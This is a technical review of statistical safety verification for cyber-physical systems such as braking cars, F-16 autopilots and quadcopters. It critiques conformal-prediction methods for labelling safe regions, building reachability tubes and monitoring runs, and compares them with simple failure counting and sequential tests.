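The lane-keeping controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the initial sideways and heading errors vary. The F-16 model has 13 state variables, but only two starting conditions vary in each scenario. In the pull-up scenario, the researchers deliberately changed the controller's settings to produce violations. These cases suggest that the method works for systems with complicated dynamics, because the surrogate only has to model how robustness depends on a few parameters.

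The researchers checked their maps against simulations on a fine grid. The match was poor for ground-collision avoidance, in which the aircraft dives and the autopilot must level the wings and pull up. Fan and colleagues attribute this to robustness rising and falling repeatedly across the region, and say the method "errs on the side of safety" by marking the region unsafe. In the later paper, Qin and colleagues explain more specifically that most of the simulated robustness values are negative, so the surrogate fits those best and its predictions are too low. Both papers recommend more simulations per region and perhaps a different surrogate, such as a deep neural network.

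The later explanation is plausible, especially for a surrogate that is linear within each region. But a wrong "unsafe" label is statistically no more cautious than a wrong "safe" one, because "unsafe" means that at least 95% of the runs fail. The cautious label would have been "unknown". Fan and colleagues also mention that their program departed from the algorithm by marking an undecided region of the minimum size unsafe if it found a single failing run there. The "unsafe" column may therefore include both regions where nearly every run fails and regions where the program found only one failure, and the guarantee covers only the former.

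### Can any number of simulations be enough?

Qin and colleagues write that their method can potentially provide the required guarantee "with any number of samples", because a poor surrogate gets a wider interval. This is true only if the interval may be infinite. In the pancreas study, 10 simulations per region leave 5 for calibration. The formula requires the ⌈6 × 0.95⌉ = 6th-smallest of five errors, which does not exist. Every region should therefore have stayed unknown, however small it became, yet the published table shows no unknown volume.

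The program must have used some finite d instead. If it took the largest of the five errors, the guaranteed coverage would be 5/6, or about 83%. With an even split between training and calibration, a finite 95% interval needs at least 38 simulations per region, 19 of them for calibration.

The results suggest that the shortage mattered. The study simulates an adolescent patient with type 1 diabetes who eats two to five meals a day of varying size and timing. For the two-meal case in the table, the method labelled about 54.5% of the space unsafe, close to the grid's 52.47%. Fan and colleagues also tested a glucose limit of 170. The method labelled the entire space safe for every number of meals, but on their own grid the share that violated this limit was 0% with two meals, 1.2% with three, 4.7% with four and 6.6% with five.

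If D is uniform, the five-meal result exceeds the promised maximum of 5%. This is not surprising with only five calibration runs, because at a failure rate of 6.6% the chance that all five pass is 0.934⁵, or 71%. The 2024 paper omits the grid figures for three or more meals and lists the limit in those cases as 155.

### Comparison with value-at-risk

Qin and colleagues compared their labels with two risk measures. Value-at-risk at 95% is the level that a loss stays at or below in at least 95% of runs. It gives a lower bound on the robustness ρ when the loss is −ρ, and an upper bound when the loss is ρ. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in the worst 5% of runs, so it also reflects how severe those runs are.

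Suppose the six lowest robustness values among 100 braking runs are −4, −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. Value-at-risk excludes the worst five and gives a lower bound of 1.5 metres, so the region passes. Conditional value-at-risk averages the worst five and gives −1.1 metres, so the region does not pass, even though only 3% of the runs fail and the conformal label allows 5%. The two measures can give different results for a region even when the data contain no uncertainty.

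The researchers estimated value-at-risk from the matching percentile of the simulated values. This estimate isn't corrected for small sample size, so it lacks the finite-sample guarantee of a conformal interval. Their printed formula for conditional value-at-risk is also puzzling because it averages over levels from 0 to 95%, which leaves out the worst 5% of runs. If their program follows the formula, the conditional value-at-risk columns don't measure the tail.

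The table gives the share of regions where the conformal method's label of safe or unsafe differed from the risk measure's result. Qin and colleagues report a maximum disagreement of less than 5%.

| Simulations per region | Conditional value-at-risk, loss −ρ | Value-at-risk, loss −ρ | Conditional value-at-risk, loss ρ | Value-at-risk, loss ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.7% | 3.6% | 56.3% | 71.4% |
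| 10 | 4.9% | 15.0% | 29.0% | 46.4% |
| 50 | 10.1% | 6.0% | 26.0% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The statement is correct for 100 or more simulations, and the results for 200, 300 and 500, left out here, are similar. With 5 to 50 simulations, ten of the twelve figures are above 5%. Some of these are based on very few regions. For example, the 71.4% is five out of seven. The rows for 5 and 10 simulations have the same problem as the pancreas study, because the formula would have left every region unknown and there would have been no labels to disagree with.

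Even when the methods agree on a region's label, they can differ on the margin. With −ρ as the loss and at least 100 simulations, the value-at-risk bound fell below the conformal range in about a quarter of the regions. Qin and colleagues suggest that the surrogate's training runs can miss rare unsafe points, which makes v_min too optimistic, whereas the risk measures use the simulated robustness directly. They recommend examining any region where the methods disagree more closely.

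### The regions that pass are the lucky ones

Both papers conclude with a theorem that if θ is drawn from D restricted to the union of the safe regions, the run meets its specification with probability at least 1 − ε. They derive this by averaging the guarantees of the individual regions. However, those guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over all calibration sets, including those that would have left a region unknown. Keeping only the regions that passed also selects for calibration sets that happened to give favorable results.

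Suppose that failures are scattered so finely that 10% of the runs fail in every region, however small. None of these regions deserves the label "safe" at ε = 0.05. Suppose also that the surrogate predicts the passing runs almost perfectly. With 50 calibration runs, d is the second-largest error, so a region passes if at most one of its 50 calibration runs fails. The probability of this is

0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 0.005 + 0.029 = 0.034.

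Out of 1,000 such regions, the algorithm would label about 34 safe. Each of the 34 fails in 10% of runs, so their union also fails in 10% of runs, and the theorem's figure of 5% is too low by a factor of two.

Splitting makes this worse because the method tests the pieces of every unknown region again, and each piece has another chance of being labeled safe. After ten rounds, the expected share of the space labeled safe is 1 − 0.966¹⁰, or about 29%, even though the system has not changed.

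The marginal guarantee implies only that, for a region fixed in advance, the probability that the algorithm labels it safe and the next run from it then fails is at most ε. For any fixed set of regions, failures inside those labeled safe therefore have a total probability of at most ε under D, on average over the calibration sets. This probability is a share of all runs, including those that start outside the safe regions. With ε = 5%, if half of all runs start in regions labeled safe, the failure rate there could be about 10%. In the ground-collision study, only 3.91% of the space was labeled safe, so under a uniform D the 5% bound exceeds the probability of the whole safe region and gives no information.

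Statisticians know this problem from other settings. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) fitted regression trees, which divide data into regions with similar outcomes, to simulated data. They then put a standard 90% confidence interval around the mean of a region the tree had chosen. When the data contained no real pattern, the interval contained the true mean in only 36% of 2,000 simulated datasets. With a strong pattern, coverage was 91%, because the tree picked nearly the same region every time. Similarly, the false safe labels matter most when few regions are truly safe. If nearly all regions fail in far less than 5% of runs, selection does little harm.

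In the regression tree, the same data determine both a region's boundaries and the estimate within it. Fan and colleagues draw new runs after each cut, so a region's boundaries do not depend on its calibration runs, although its label still depends on the runs that are supposed to justify it. Qin and colleagues suggest saving time by reusing a region's simulations in its sub-regions. The boundaries would then depend on the calibration data again, because the algorithm only cuts a region if those simulations were inconclusive.

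### Repairing the guarantee

One fix is to limit the probability that a bad region passes, where a bad region is one in which more than a fraction ε of runs fail. In a region labeled safe, every prediction is at least v_min, which is larger than d, so any failing run has an error larger than d. If d is the largest calibration error, the region can therefore pass only if none of its n calibration runs fails. For a bad region, the probability of this is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = δ = 0.05, the calibration-conditional rule requires 59 runs, which keeps this probability below 5%.

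The surrogate helps choose the cuts and predicts the margin, but by the same reasoning it doesn't make it any easier to establish that a region is safe. With the usual k, a region can pass only if at most n − k calibration runs fail, which an engineer could check by counting failures. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that statistical model checking may need fewer simulations, but reply that it typically learns no surrogate and produces no map.

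A 5% chance for each bad region still adds up over hundreds of regions. To make all the labels correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, the engineer can give each of M regions a chance of δ/M. For the 364 regions of the mountain car and δ = 0.05, this requires

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05/364, so n ≥ 174.

That is about three and a half times the 50 calibration runs in the experiment. The number of runs needed per region grows only with the logarithm of M, so certifying ten times as many regions would take about 45 more runs per region.

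However, the engineer doesn't know M in advance, because the algorithm determines how many regions to explore as it runs. One solution is to allow the j-th region a chance of error of δ/(j(j+1)). These chances add up to at most δ however long the algorithm runs, and the 364th region then needs 289 calibration runs. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) criticises another data-driven verification method for omitting this kind of correction. That method uses the same δ at several stages of inference, so the chance of an error somewhere can exceed δ.

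*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides ε between regions instead of δ. It bounds the errors of a car's perception system. One trajectory can pass through several regions, so the regions' miscoverage levels have to add up to ε. A search algorithm chooses the region boundaries and the shares of ε together. It tends to give a larger share to regions with large errors, which tightens the bounds there. A region with too little data for its share gets an infinite bound. If ε = 0.05 is split equally between ten regions, each gets 0.005 and needs at least 199 calibration runs for a finite bound.

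An engineer who only needs a guarantee for the union of the safe regions can use fewer runs. After all the labels are final, the engineer draws 59 fresh runs from D restricted to that union. If none fails, the failure probability in the union is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. In the example where every region fails 10% of the time, the chance of passing this test is 0.2%. The bound applies to the average over the union, so it doesn't certify any single region. If the test fails, the engineer can't drop the worst regions and test again at the same δ, because that would introduce selection again.

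There are also conformal methods that account for selection, but they suit a slightly different problem. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) seeks valid intervals for new cases selected by a threshold. It applies the same threshold to the calibration cases and computes the interval from those that pass. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) aims for coverage given that a case was selected, and allows the selection rule to depend on the calibration data.

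For the braking car, an engineer could train one surrogate for the whole of D, allow driving only where it predicts at least 3 metres of robustness, and calibrate on the runs whose predictions meet that threshold. If the threshold was fixed beforehand, the ordinary marginal guarantee applies to the permitted conditions. This does not directly correct the region labels, because a label applies to a whole region and all its calibration runs pass or fail together.

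Neufeld and colleagues argue that a guarantee should hold given the selection actually made, and show that corrections for many comparisons don't ensure this. In one of their simulations, corrected 90% intervals for the apparent best of several candidates were right 98% of the time overall, but only about 81% of the time when the wrong candidate was selected. Safety labels can't have this stronger guarantee without further assumptions, because if every region fails 10% of the time, any region that passes has a false label, however strict the test. An engineer can make such a pass very unlikely but can't guarantee that a region is safe given that it passed.

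### Many parameters

Cutting a region through a point along each of its q parameters produces 2^q smaller regions, which is 4 for two parameters and 1,024 for ten. With 100 simulations per region, a single cut in ten dimensions would require 102,400 simulations. The naive version halves the region along one parameter at a time, which only delays the growth in simulations, because halving its width along all ten parameters still produces 1,024 regions.

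Esposito and Picchiami (2022), in *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*, object that the method therefore "suffers from a combinatorial explosion in high dimensions". Fan and colleagues had recognised this problem and proposed using Gaussian processes to choose the splits, since well-placed splits leave fewer regions to explore. On the mountain car problem, which has two parameters, the saving was 20%. Their root split, which also uses a Gaussian process, needed more regions than random halving did.

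Even perfect cuts would have to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. Suppose this boundary runs across the whole space and the smallest regions are 1/32 as wide as the space in each direction. Covering the boundary takes about 32 of these regions with two parameters, but about 32⁴, or a million, with five. The engineer can stop at larger regions, but then more of the space stays unknown.

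The pancreas study had the most parameters, ten in total, because Fan and colleagues varied both the time and the size of five meals. But the method labelled that whole space safe, possibly without splitting it, so the result is weak evidence that splitting works in ten dimensions.

Esposito and Picchiami instead train a single surrogate for the whole space. They estimate its average relative error with an algorithm that keeps simulating until the estimate is accurate enough. The number of simulations needed does not depend on the number of parameters. They then run the surrogate many times to estimate the average of a performance measure. On a model of a water-pumping system, direct simulation took about 60,600 runs and six hours. The surrogate method took 1,000 training runs, about 4,500 certification runs and 32 minutes in total. The two estimates were 0.147 and 0.148.

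Their method can't be more accurate than the surrogate's average error allows, and it reports failure if that error is above the target. With many parameters, an accurate global surrogate may need many more training runs, and they left tests on higher-dimensional problems for later work. The result is also narrower, since the method gives one average over all conditions and doesn't map where the system is safe.

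## How can a guarantee cover a whole trajectory?

A robustness interval or a region label applies to one specification. Suppose an engineer has certified that the braking car keeps its distance and now also wants to limit its speed close to the obstacle. Every simulated run has a new robustness value, and the surrogate needs new training and calibration. The engineer can instead bound the trajectory itself by computing a tube, a range for every state variable at every time step, that contains the whole trajectory of a new run with probability at least 1 − ε. If every trajectory in the tube meets a specification, a new run meets it with at least that probability. The engineer can check a hundred specifications this way without correcting for their number, because all the ones that pass hold whenever the trajectory stays inside the tube.

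Tubes also suit simulators that are themselves random. In Fan and colleagues' setup, only the draw of θ is random, but many simulators add gusts or sensor noise at every time step. With 12 state variables and 100 steps, treating each disturbance as another entry of θ would add 1,200 entries. It is simpler to predict one trajectory from each starting state and count the effect of the noise as prediction error. The tube must then be wide enough to contain most of the variation the noise causes, however good the surrogate is.

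### From a predicted trajectory to a tube

In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023) build a tube in three steps:

1. Simulate runs from random starting states and train a neural network to predict every state variable at every time step from the starting state.
2. Pass the whole set of possible starting states through the network with a reachability tool, which computes a set that encloses all the network's outputs.
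3. Measure the network's errors on calibration runs and widen the enclosure by the resulting bounds.

Step 2 verifies the network exhaustively. This is infeasible for the system itself but feasible for the network, which is a known formula of moderate size. Its units are ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is linear on each of many pieces of its input space. NNV, a toolbox for verifying neural networks, can follow every piece exactly. This is slow, so NNV also has a faster mode that encloses the possible outputs more loosely. Splitting the set of starting states into small parts and processing each separately tightens the enclosure.

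The true trajectory is the prediction plus an error. The prediction always lies in the enclosure, so the trajectory can leave the tube only if the error exceeds its bound. Conformal inference limits how often the error does this.

In the braking example, suppose the gap starts at 26 metres and the speed starts between 14 and 15 metres per second. Suppose also that the network predicts the gap perfectly for a friction of 0.5, but actual friction varies a little between runs, and that calibration gives the half-widths below for ε = 0.05.

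| Time (s) | Predicted gap (m) | Half-width (m) | Tube (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 to 14.5 | 0.4 | 13.1 to 14.9 |
| 2 | 6.0 to 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 to 9.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 to 6.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 to 8.4 |

With at least 95% probability, the gap is never below 1 metre at these times, is still above 4 metres after two seconds, and ends below 10 metres. The engineer can't certify a minimum gap of 2 metres, because the tube reaches down to 1.5 metres. The tube gives no bound between time steps, so the steps have to be short enough that the system moves little from one to the next.

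### Adding the error probabilities

The 2023 method calibrates each component (one state variable at one time step) separately. The probability that at least one component exceeds its bound is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. To keep that sum at ε, the method gives each of the m components a miscoverage level of ε/m.

For 12 state variables over 50 steps, m is 600. With ε = 0.05, each component gets 0.05/600, or 1 in 12,000, and a finite bound requires

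n ≥ 12,000 − 1 = 11,999

calibration runs. Hashemi and colleagues print a formula for the minimum that gives 23,999, about twice the number needed.

One of their experiments nevertheless has too few calibration runs. The researchers report a tube for ε = 0.01 for simulated quadcopter trajectories with 600 components. This requires 59,999 runs, but they generated 40,000. Even using the largest error for every component, they could only guarantee a miss probability of at most 600/40,001, or 1.5%. The other two case studies had enough runs. The adaptive cruise control trajectories, with 300 components, needed 29,999 runs and had 40,000. Laubloomis, a seven-variable benchmark simulated for 200 steps, needed 139,999 and had 160,000.

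The sum is a worst case, reached only if different components miss on different runs. Errors within a run usually occur together. If a gust has pushed the quadcopter off course at step 30, it is probably still off course at step 31, so the sum counts the same bad run many times.

### One score for the whole run

A year later, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, gave each calibration run a single nonconformity score, its largest scaled error:

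score = max over j of |error of component j| / u_j.

The scales u_j are positive numbers that make metres comparable with radians per second, and small early errors comparable with large late ones. If q is the k-th smallest score, the half-width for component j is q·u_j. A new run's score is at most q exactly when all its errors are within their half-widths, so one ranking argument covers all 600 components. For ε = 0.05, this requires at least 19 calibration runs, the same minimum as for bounding a single number.

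The half-widths in the braking table could come from scales of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 metres and q = 2. A calibration run with errors of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.5 metres has scaled errors of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5, so its score is 1.5.

The rule for calibration-conditional coverage also carries over, so 59 runs are still enough for δ = 0.05, regardless of the number of components. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses this stronger type of guarantee for tubes built around a least-squares model.

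The guarantee holds for any scales the engineer fixes before looking at the calibration runs, but poor scales make the tube wider than necessary. If u is far too small for the gap at three seconds, that component determines nearly every score, and the tube becomes too wide at the other times. The 2024 method therefore adjusts the scales on another separate set of runs. Each component's new scale is the largest ratio of its error to the score of the same run. The new scale is never larger than the old one, and every run in the set keeps its score. For example, if the largest ratio for the gap at one second is 0.15 metres, its scale falls from 0.2 to 0.15 metres. If q remains about 2 in the final calibration, the half-width there falls from 0.4 to 0.3 metres and the others stay the same.

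The tube can still be too wide for specifications that combine several variables. If the cruise controller's tube allows an error of 2 metres in each car's position, it allows an error of 4 metres in the distance between them, even if the two position errors are nearly always in the same direction. In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025) use principal component analysis to find directions along which the errors are uncorrelated. Bounding the errors along these directions gives a box that fits the errors more closely.

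*PCA-DDReach* also replaces the large network with several small ones. Each predicts one segment of the trajectory directly from the starting state, so errors do not build up from one segment to the next. Small networks are faster to train, and they make the exact mode of the reachability tool more practical. The researchers tested this version on a 12-variable quadcopter and a 27-variable model of a car's powertrain.

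Later work applies maximum scores to motion planning. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) uses each calibration trajectory's largest normalised error to build a tube for an articulated vehicle, then checks its safety constraints against every state in the tube. It notes that uncertainty about orientation can greatly enlarge the area a trailer might occupy, even when the predicted path is nearly straight. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) considers both adding the probabilities over time steps and using a joint bound for the whole series, and describes the joint bound as more efficient.

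### Training for the worst errors

Neural networks usually learn by minimising the mean squared error, but the width of a tube depends on a high percentile of the scores. Suppose one network is off by 0.5 metres on 90 out of 100 runs and by 3 metres on the other ten, while a second is off by 1.1 metres on every run. The first has the smaller mean squared error, 1.13 compared with 1.21. But at ε = 0.05, its tube needs a half-width of 3 metres, compared with 1.1 metres for the second.

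Hashemi and colleagues therefore train on the percentile directly. They make q a trainable number alongside the network's weights and the scales, and minimise a loss with two terms. The first is the lopsided penalty from quantile regression, applied to the scores, which for ε = 0.05 pulls q towards their 95th percentile. The second term is

q × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_m),

the sum of all the half-widths. A large weight on the first term keeps q close to the true percentile while training reduces the sum. Minimising q alone would fail, because very large scales would bring every score close to zero without making the tube any narrower.

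Training also penalises networks whose predictions change sharply with the starting state, because a reachability tool can magnify small approximation errors in such a network until the enclosure is useless. Calibration works as before, so the coverage guarantee holds even if the new loss doesn't help. Neither loss limits how far the remaining 5% of runs can go outside the tube.

### Experiments with tubes

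The 2024 method can also use robust conformal inference to allow for a difference between the simulator and reality, but three of the experiments set that allowance to zero. Those experiments take their calibration and test runs from the same simulator.

| System | Components | Guaranteed coverage | Calibration runs | Scores within the bound | Runs inside the tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic system | 100 | 95% | 10,000 | 95.05% | 96.31% |
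| Quadcopter | 1,200 | 99.99% | 20,000 | 99.99% | 100% |
| Time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator | 100 | 99.99% | 30,000 | 99.99% | 99.99% |

The researchers measured the share of scores within the bound on 300,000 new runs and the share of trajectories inside the tube on 10,000. The first share is close to the guaranteed coverage, as expected. The second can be higher because the tube encloses predictions from all starting states, so a run with an unusually large error can still stay inside it. For the two systems with a 99.99% guarantee, 10,000 runs would contain only about one miss at the permitted rate, so the last column is a weak test of them. The 300,000 runs would contain about 30, so the column of scores is more informative.

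A neural-network controller keeps the quadcopter hovering, and the simulation covers five seconds in steps of 0.05 seconds. Predicting all 1,200 components of a trajectory would have been impractical, so the surrogate network predicts every second step and the researchers interpolate the steps between. Training took about two hours, and computing the enclosure took under three minutes. The researchers chose the oscillator because it is unstable. Its trajectories move apart even though they all start within a square 0.005 units wide.

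Hashemi and colleagues show the widths of the tubes in plots, without a table of numbers. For the periodic system, they trained two networks of the same size, one on the mean squared error and the other on the percentile loss, and the second gave the narrower tube. Some of this gain may come from the scales, because the second network learned its scales during training, while those for the first came from the largest training error of each component. On the oscillator, leaving out the later adjustment of the scales made the tube wider.

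For the quadcopter, they calculate that the 2023 method would need at least 24 million calibration runs, compared with 10,000 for the new one. The larger figure comes from the formula that overstates the minimum by a factor of two. The exact minimums are 11,999,999 and 9,999, a ratio of about 1,200 to one, which is the number of components. They did not run the earlier method on this task, so the experiment shows that the new method needs less data but doesn't measure how much narrower its tube is when both methods have enough runs.

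### Forecasting the rest of a run

A tube computed in advance has to allow for every starting state. Once a run is under way, the observed states can narrow down what will happen next. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) use these states to predict whether the run will violate a specification in Signal Temporal Logic. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, forecasts the remaining states, and conformal inference bounds the robustness in one of two ways.

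The direct variant computes the robustness of the forecast and of the actual trajectory for every calibration run. The score is the forecast robustness minus the actual robustness, so it is high when the forecast overestimated the robustness. The monitor clears a new run when the run's forecast robustness exceeds C, the k-th smallest calibration score.

The indirect variant first bounds the error in the forecast state at each of H future steps, with a miscoverage level of ε/H per step. It then finds the lowest value that each basic statement, such as "the gap is at least 1 metre", could take within those bounds. Finally, it combines these lowest values using the usual rules for "and", "always" and "eventually" to get a lower bound on the robustness.

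Suppose that one second into a braking run, the forecast gaps are 6 metres at two seconds and 3.5 metres at three, and the forecast robustness is 2.5 metres. If C is 1.2 metres, the direct variant gives a lower bound of 1.3 metres, so the monitor clears the run. Suppose the indirect variant bounds the error in the forecast gap at 1.5 metres at two seconds and 2.8 metres at three. The gap could then fall to 0.7 metres, which makes the lower bound −0.3 metres, so the monitor can't clear the run.

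The direct variant gives tighter bounds and needs few calibration runs, but an engineer has to recompute the scores for each new specification. The LSTM needs no retraining, because its state forecasts do not depend on the specification. The indirect variant can use the same state bounds for any specification, and it shows which part of a specification is at risk. Its bounds widen as the forecast gets longer, because distant states are harder to predict and ε/H shrinks.

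Lindemann and colleagues compared the variants on a simulated F-16 avoiding the ground. The specification requires the altitude to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. For ε = 0.05, the indirect variant needs at least 3,999 calibration flights. With the 5,680 available, it uses the largest error at every step, whereas the direct variant uses the 284th-largest of its 5,680 scores. The indirect variant's robustness estimates were therefore more cautious. On 100 test flights, the direct bound held 96 times, and neither variant cleared a flight that later violated the specification.

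A second test used the driving simulator CARLA, in which two neural-network controllers steer a car through a long left turn. One specification limits the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and the other requires it to return promptly after drifting. Because CARLA runs in real time, the researchers had only 200 calibration runs per controller and tested only the direct variant.

| Controller | Specification | Bound held, out of 100 runs | Cleared but violated |
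|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | stay near the centre | 95 | 1 |
| Imitation learning | return after drifting | 98 | 1 |
| Control barrier function | stay near the centre | 95 | 0 |
| Control barrier function | return after drifting | 92 | 2 |

The 92 is only about one standard deviation below the guaranteed 95, given the chance variation in both the calibration and test runs. Each result applies only to a forecast made at one fixed moment in the turn. A monitor that issues a new forecast every second has more chances to be wrong, and a controller that reacts to the forecasts changes the trajectories that the calibration runs are supposed to represent.

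*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to recalibrate for each specification, and its guarantee can cover all moments of a run at once. The monitor takes only images as input and checks statements about the recent past. A network estimates the robustness of a fixed list of basic statements, such as "the pedestrian was at least 2 metres away throughout the last ten steps". Combining these with "and" and "or" only involves taking minimums and maximums of the estimates, which can't increase the largest error. If every estimate is within 0.3 metres of the truth, the estimate for any combination is too, so one calibration covers them all.

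The researchers compared this with a simpler monitor that estimates only current distances and speeds and assembles the history from its earlier estimates. On a simulated pedestrian crossing, the building blocks gave bounds up to four times tighter for long histories, but the simpler monitor did better for short ones. Both reached the guaranteed coverage on real driving data from Waymo.

### Missed warnings

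Lindemann and colleagues state that if the forecast robustness exceeds C, the run meets its specification with probability at least 1 − ε. But their proof bounds missed failures as a share of all runs, so, as with the region labels, it does not guarantee this probability among the runs the monitor clears. The bound is of little use when failures are rare. If a system fails in 2% of runs, a monitor that cleared every run without checking it would satisfy the bound for ε = 0.05.

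Feldman and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating their flight-test alarm only on unsafe flights. ε then limits the share of unsafe flights that get no timely warning, however rare unsafe flights are, and the average miss rate they measured stayed below ε. This calibration can require many simulations. A limit of 5% takes at least 19 unsafe flights, and if 1% of simulated flights are unsafe, finding 19 takes about 1,900 random runs.

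This guarantee does not limit false alarms, so an alarm that sounded on every flight would satisfy it. Feldman and colleagues therefore also measured how often safe flights passed without an alert. Their alarm predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead from its last three readings, then compares the distance to the nearest unsafe example with the distance to the nearest safe one. It gave false alarms on fewer safe flights than a version that compared the raw readings. The only design that did better applied the known acceleration limit directly to the predicted state. That is impossible when the safety requirement is a pilot's judgement or takes a long structural analysis to evaluate.

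## How rare a failure can the guarantee bound?

Engineers usually need one figure for the whole system, an upper bound on the failure probability p over the operating distribution D. A surrogate calibrated on runs from all of D provides one. Let L(θ) = ρ̂(θ) − d be the lower limit of the conformal interval at θ. If L(θ) is above zero and the true robustness is at least L(θ), the run meets its specification. A run can therefore fail only if L(θ) is at or below zero or the true robustness lies below L(θ), which gives

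p ≤ P(L(θ) ≤ 0) + ε.

P(L(θ) ≤ 0) is the share of conditions, weighted by D, that are doubtful, meaning that the surrogate can't rule out a failure in them. The engineer can estimate this share without further simulation by drawing a million values of θ from D and evaluating the surrogate at each. Only an overestimate of robustness can hide a failure, so the engineer can also replace the absolute error with the one-sided score ρ̂(θ) − ρ(θ), which usually makes d smaller.

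Both d and the doubtful share depend on the calibration runs, so with marginal coverage the inequality holds only on average. To make it hold for a particular calibration set, the engineer needs both calibration-conditional coverage and an upper confidence limit on the doubtful share, which allows for sampling error. The error probabilities of these two steps are added together.

Suppose the engineer with the braking car has 1,000 calibration runs, none of which failed, and takes the largest overestimate as d. With δ = 0.04, the probability that a new run falls below its lower limit is at most 1 − 0.04^(1/1000), or 0.32%. If 3,000 of a million surrogate evaluations are doubtful, the doubtful share is at most 0.31% with 99% confidence. Adding the two bounds gives p ≤ 0.63% with 95% confidence.

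### A better surrogate doesn't lower ε

Running the surrogate more times makes the sampling error in the doubtful share negligible, and a more accurate surrogate shrinks the share itself, perhaps to zero if the car is very safe. Neither change reduces ε, which must be at least 1/(n+1) for d to be finite.

If a surrogate predicts all 999 calibration runs to within a millimetre, the half-width d is at most a millimetre, but ε is still 0.1%. A software fault that made the car miss its braking point once in 10,000 runs would probably not appear in those 999 runs, so the data could not rule it out. Certifying p ≤ 0.0001 on average therefore takes at least 9,999 calibration runs, even with a perfect surrogate and no doubtful conditions.

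A guarantee that holds only on average is weak here, because a car that fails in 0.02% of runs, twice the permitted rate, still has a 14% chance of completing 9,999 runs without a failure.

### Counting failures

The obvious alternative is to ignore the surrogate and count. If the failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p for which this chance is below 5% are hard to reconcile with a clean record, so the 95% upper bound is the p at which it equals 5%:

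p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

If k runs fail, the exact bound is the one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only δ:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. With k = 0 this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ.

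| Target for p | Conformal minimum, on average | 95% confidence, no failures | 95% confidence, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 29,956 | 47,437 |
| 0.000001 | 999,999 | 2,995,731 | 4,743,863 |

If each simulation takes a minute, 29,956 runs take about three weeks on one computer, or five hours on 100 computers. A target of one in a million would take three weeks on the 100 computers.

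The conformal minimum is lower than the others only because its guarantee is weaker. If the engineer requires 95% confidence from the conformal method too, the miscoverage level with d as the largest error is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same as for counting. The surrogate's bound then adds the doubtful share to this level. In the braking example, counting on the same 1,000 clean runs gives p ≤ 0.30%, less than half the surrogate's 0.63%. Counting could also use the training runs, as long as they came from D.

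Counting failures, as statistical model checking does, needs no assumption beyond the independent draws of θ from D that Qin and colleagues use in their own method. Those draws are enough to make the number of failures binomial. Qin and colleagues nevertheless treat the binomial distribution as an assumption that statistical model checking makes about its yes-or-no outcomes, whereas conformal inference assumes no particular distribution.

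When failures are common, an accurate surrogate can give a tighter bound than counting failures directly. Suppose 2% of runs fail, the doubtful share is 2.1%, and the engineer has 1,000 runs for training and 1,000 for calibration. With the 5% divided as before, the surrogate's bound is about 2.45%, while counting 40 failures in all 2,000 runs gives 2.6%. The surrogate's bound is slightly tighter because a million surrogate evaluations estimate the doubtful share precisely, while the number of simulated failures varies by chance. This advantage disappears as failures become rarer, and for the small probabilities that safety requirements usually set, the calibration term makes up most of the surrogate's bound.

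### Tests that decide when to stop

The figures in the table assume that the engineer fixes n and the number of allowed failures before starting. Suppose the engineer plans for 29,956 runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 47,437 runs to try to pass under the last column. A system with p = 0.0001 passes the original test 5% of the time and the extended one another 2.6% of the time, so the total chance of a wrong pass is 7.6%.

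Sequential tests allow for this. Qin and colleagues list the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, among the tools of statistical model checking. The engineer chooses an acceptable failure probability p₀ and a larger, unacceptable one p₁. After n runs with k failures, the test compares how well the two values explain the results:

Λ = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

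To keep the chances of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the system at about 5% each, the engineer accepts it when Λ falls to 1/19, rejects it when Λ reaches 19, and otherwise simulates another run. If p ≥ p₁, the engineer then has at most a 1/19 chance of ever accepting the system, however often they look at the results.

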